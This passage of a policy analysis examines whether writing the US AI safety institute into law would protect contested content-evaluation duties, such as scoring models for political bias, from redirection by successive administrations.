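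The evidence is weaker than it looks because it comes from one agency whose founding law never mentioned false claims. Nobody in this history has tried a statute that orders an agency to do the contested work and sets limits on it. Such a law might protect the work, since officials who wanted to end it would have to defy a plain instruction rather than interpret the law's silence. But a hostile administration might still leave the posts empty. Congress can also change its mind. It stopped funding the State Department's Global Engagement Center, and a new majority closed the Office of Technology Assessment. Lewis found that a statute only halves the risk.

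Jay Obernolte's plan to write the US institute into law will test this prediction if the next Congress takes it up. The prediction would be wrong if a president closed the institute despite the law, or if a contested duty named in the law survived a hostile administration intact.

A statute would also leave open who directs the staff. According to CNA, Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to manage the institute jointly from about April 2026. A law that placed the institute inside NIST might not stop a commerce secretary from doing this again.

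Lawmakers who want an institute to moderate content would therefore have to say so in the statute, define the content and state what officials may not ask for. Such a bill would probably be harder to pass than institute bills have been so far. The House science committee approved Obernolte's bill unanimously when the institute had no such duties, and some of those Republicans would surely have voted differently if it had.

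### A new government may redirect content judgements

The Trump administration partly changed the direction of the US institute, although critics of government work on speech usually expect a sympathetic administration to end such work. An instruction to the institute's partners about "ideological bias" replaced one about fairness, developers who sell to the government must now meet a neutrality standard, and evaluators began scoring the politics of Chinese models. The Media Research Center had wanted the institute closed, so the administration was not simply following its allies' wishes.

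At CISA, the FBI and the State Department, the administration ended the disputed work without giving those offices an opposite version of it. British Labour ministers narrowed their institute's remit but did not turn it towards subjects of their own. The administration did redirect the American institute, perhaps because its staff could test answers on new subjects, which the new government wanted done. CISA's email chain with Twitter was harder to adapt.

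The next change of party in the White House will test the prediction better. It fails if a Democratic president removes the neutrality conditions without replacing them and evaluators stop scoring political answers, and it holds if the conditions stay and the examples of bias change. Khanna's request for more work on misinformation, made in his letter, is early evidence for the second outcome.

The officials' new closeness to the White House makes redirection easier. In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists says she hopes for "nonpartisan or bipartisan" technical experts in such posts. Good appointments would help but wouldn't solve the problem in content work, because experts of any party still need someone to decide which answers count as slanted.

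The same article compares AI testing with the government's car safety programme, in which researchers crash cars, publish the results and set standards. An election doesn't change the forces that a crash test measures on a dummy, but it can change which political narratives a government lists as misleading. Anyone who gives an institute the power to score lawful political answers should assume that their opponents will one day write that list. That is a reason to publish every question and reference answer from the start, and to keep the scores out of purchasing rules, where a developer can lose money for disagreeing with the reference answers.
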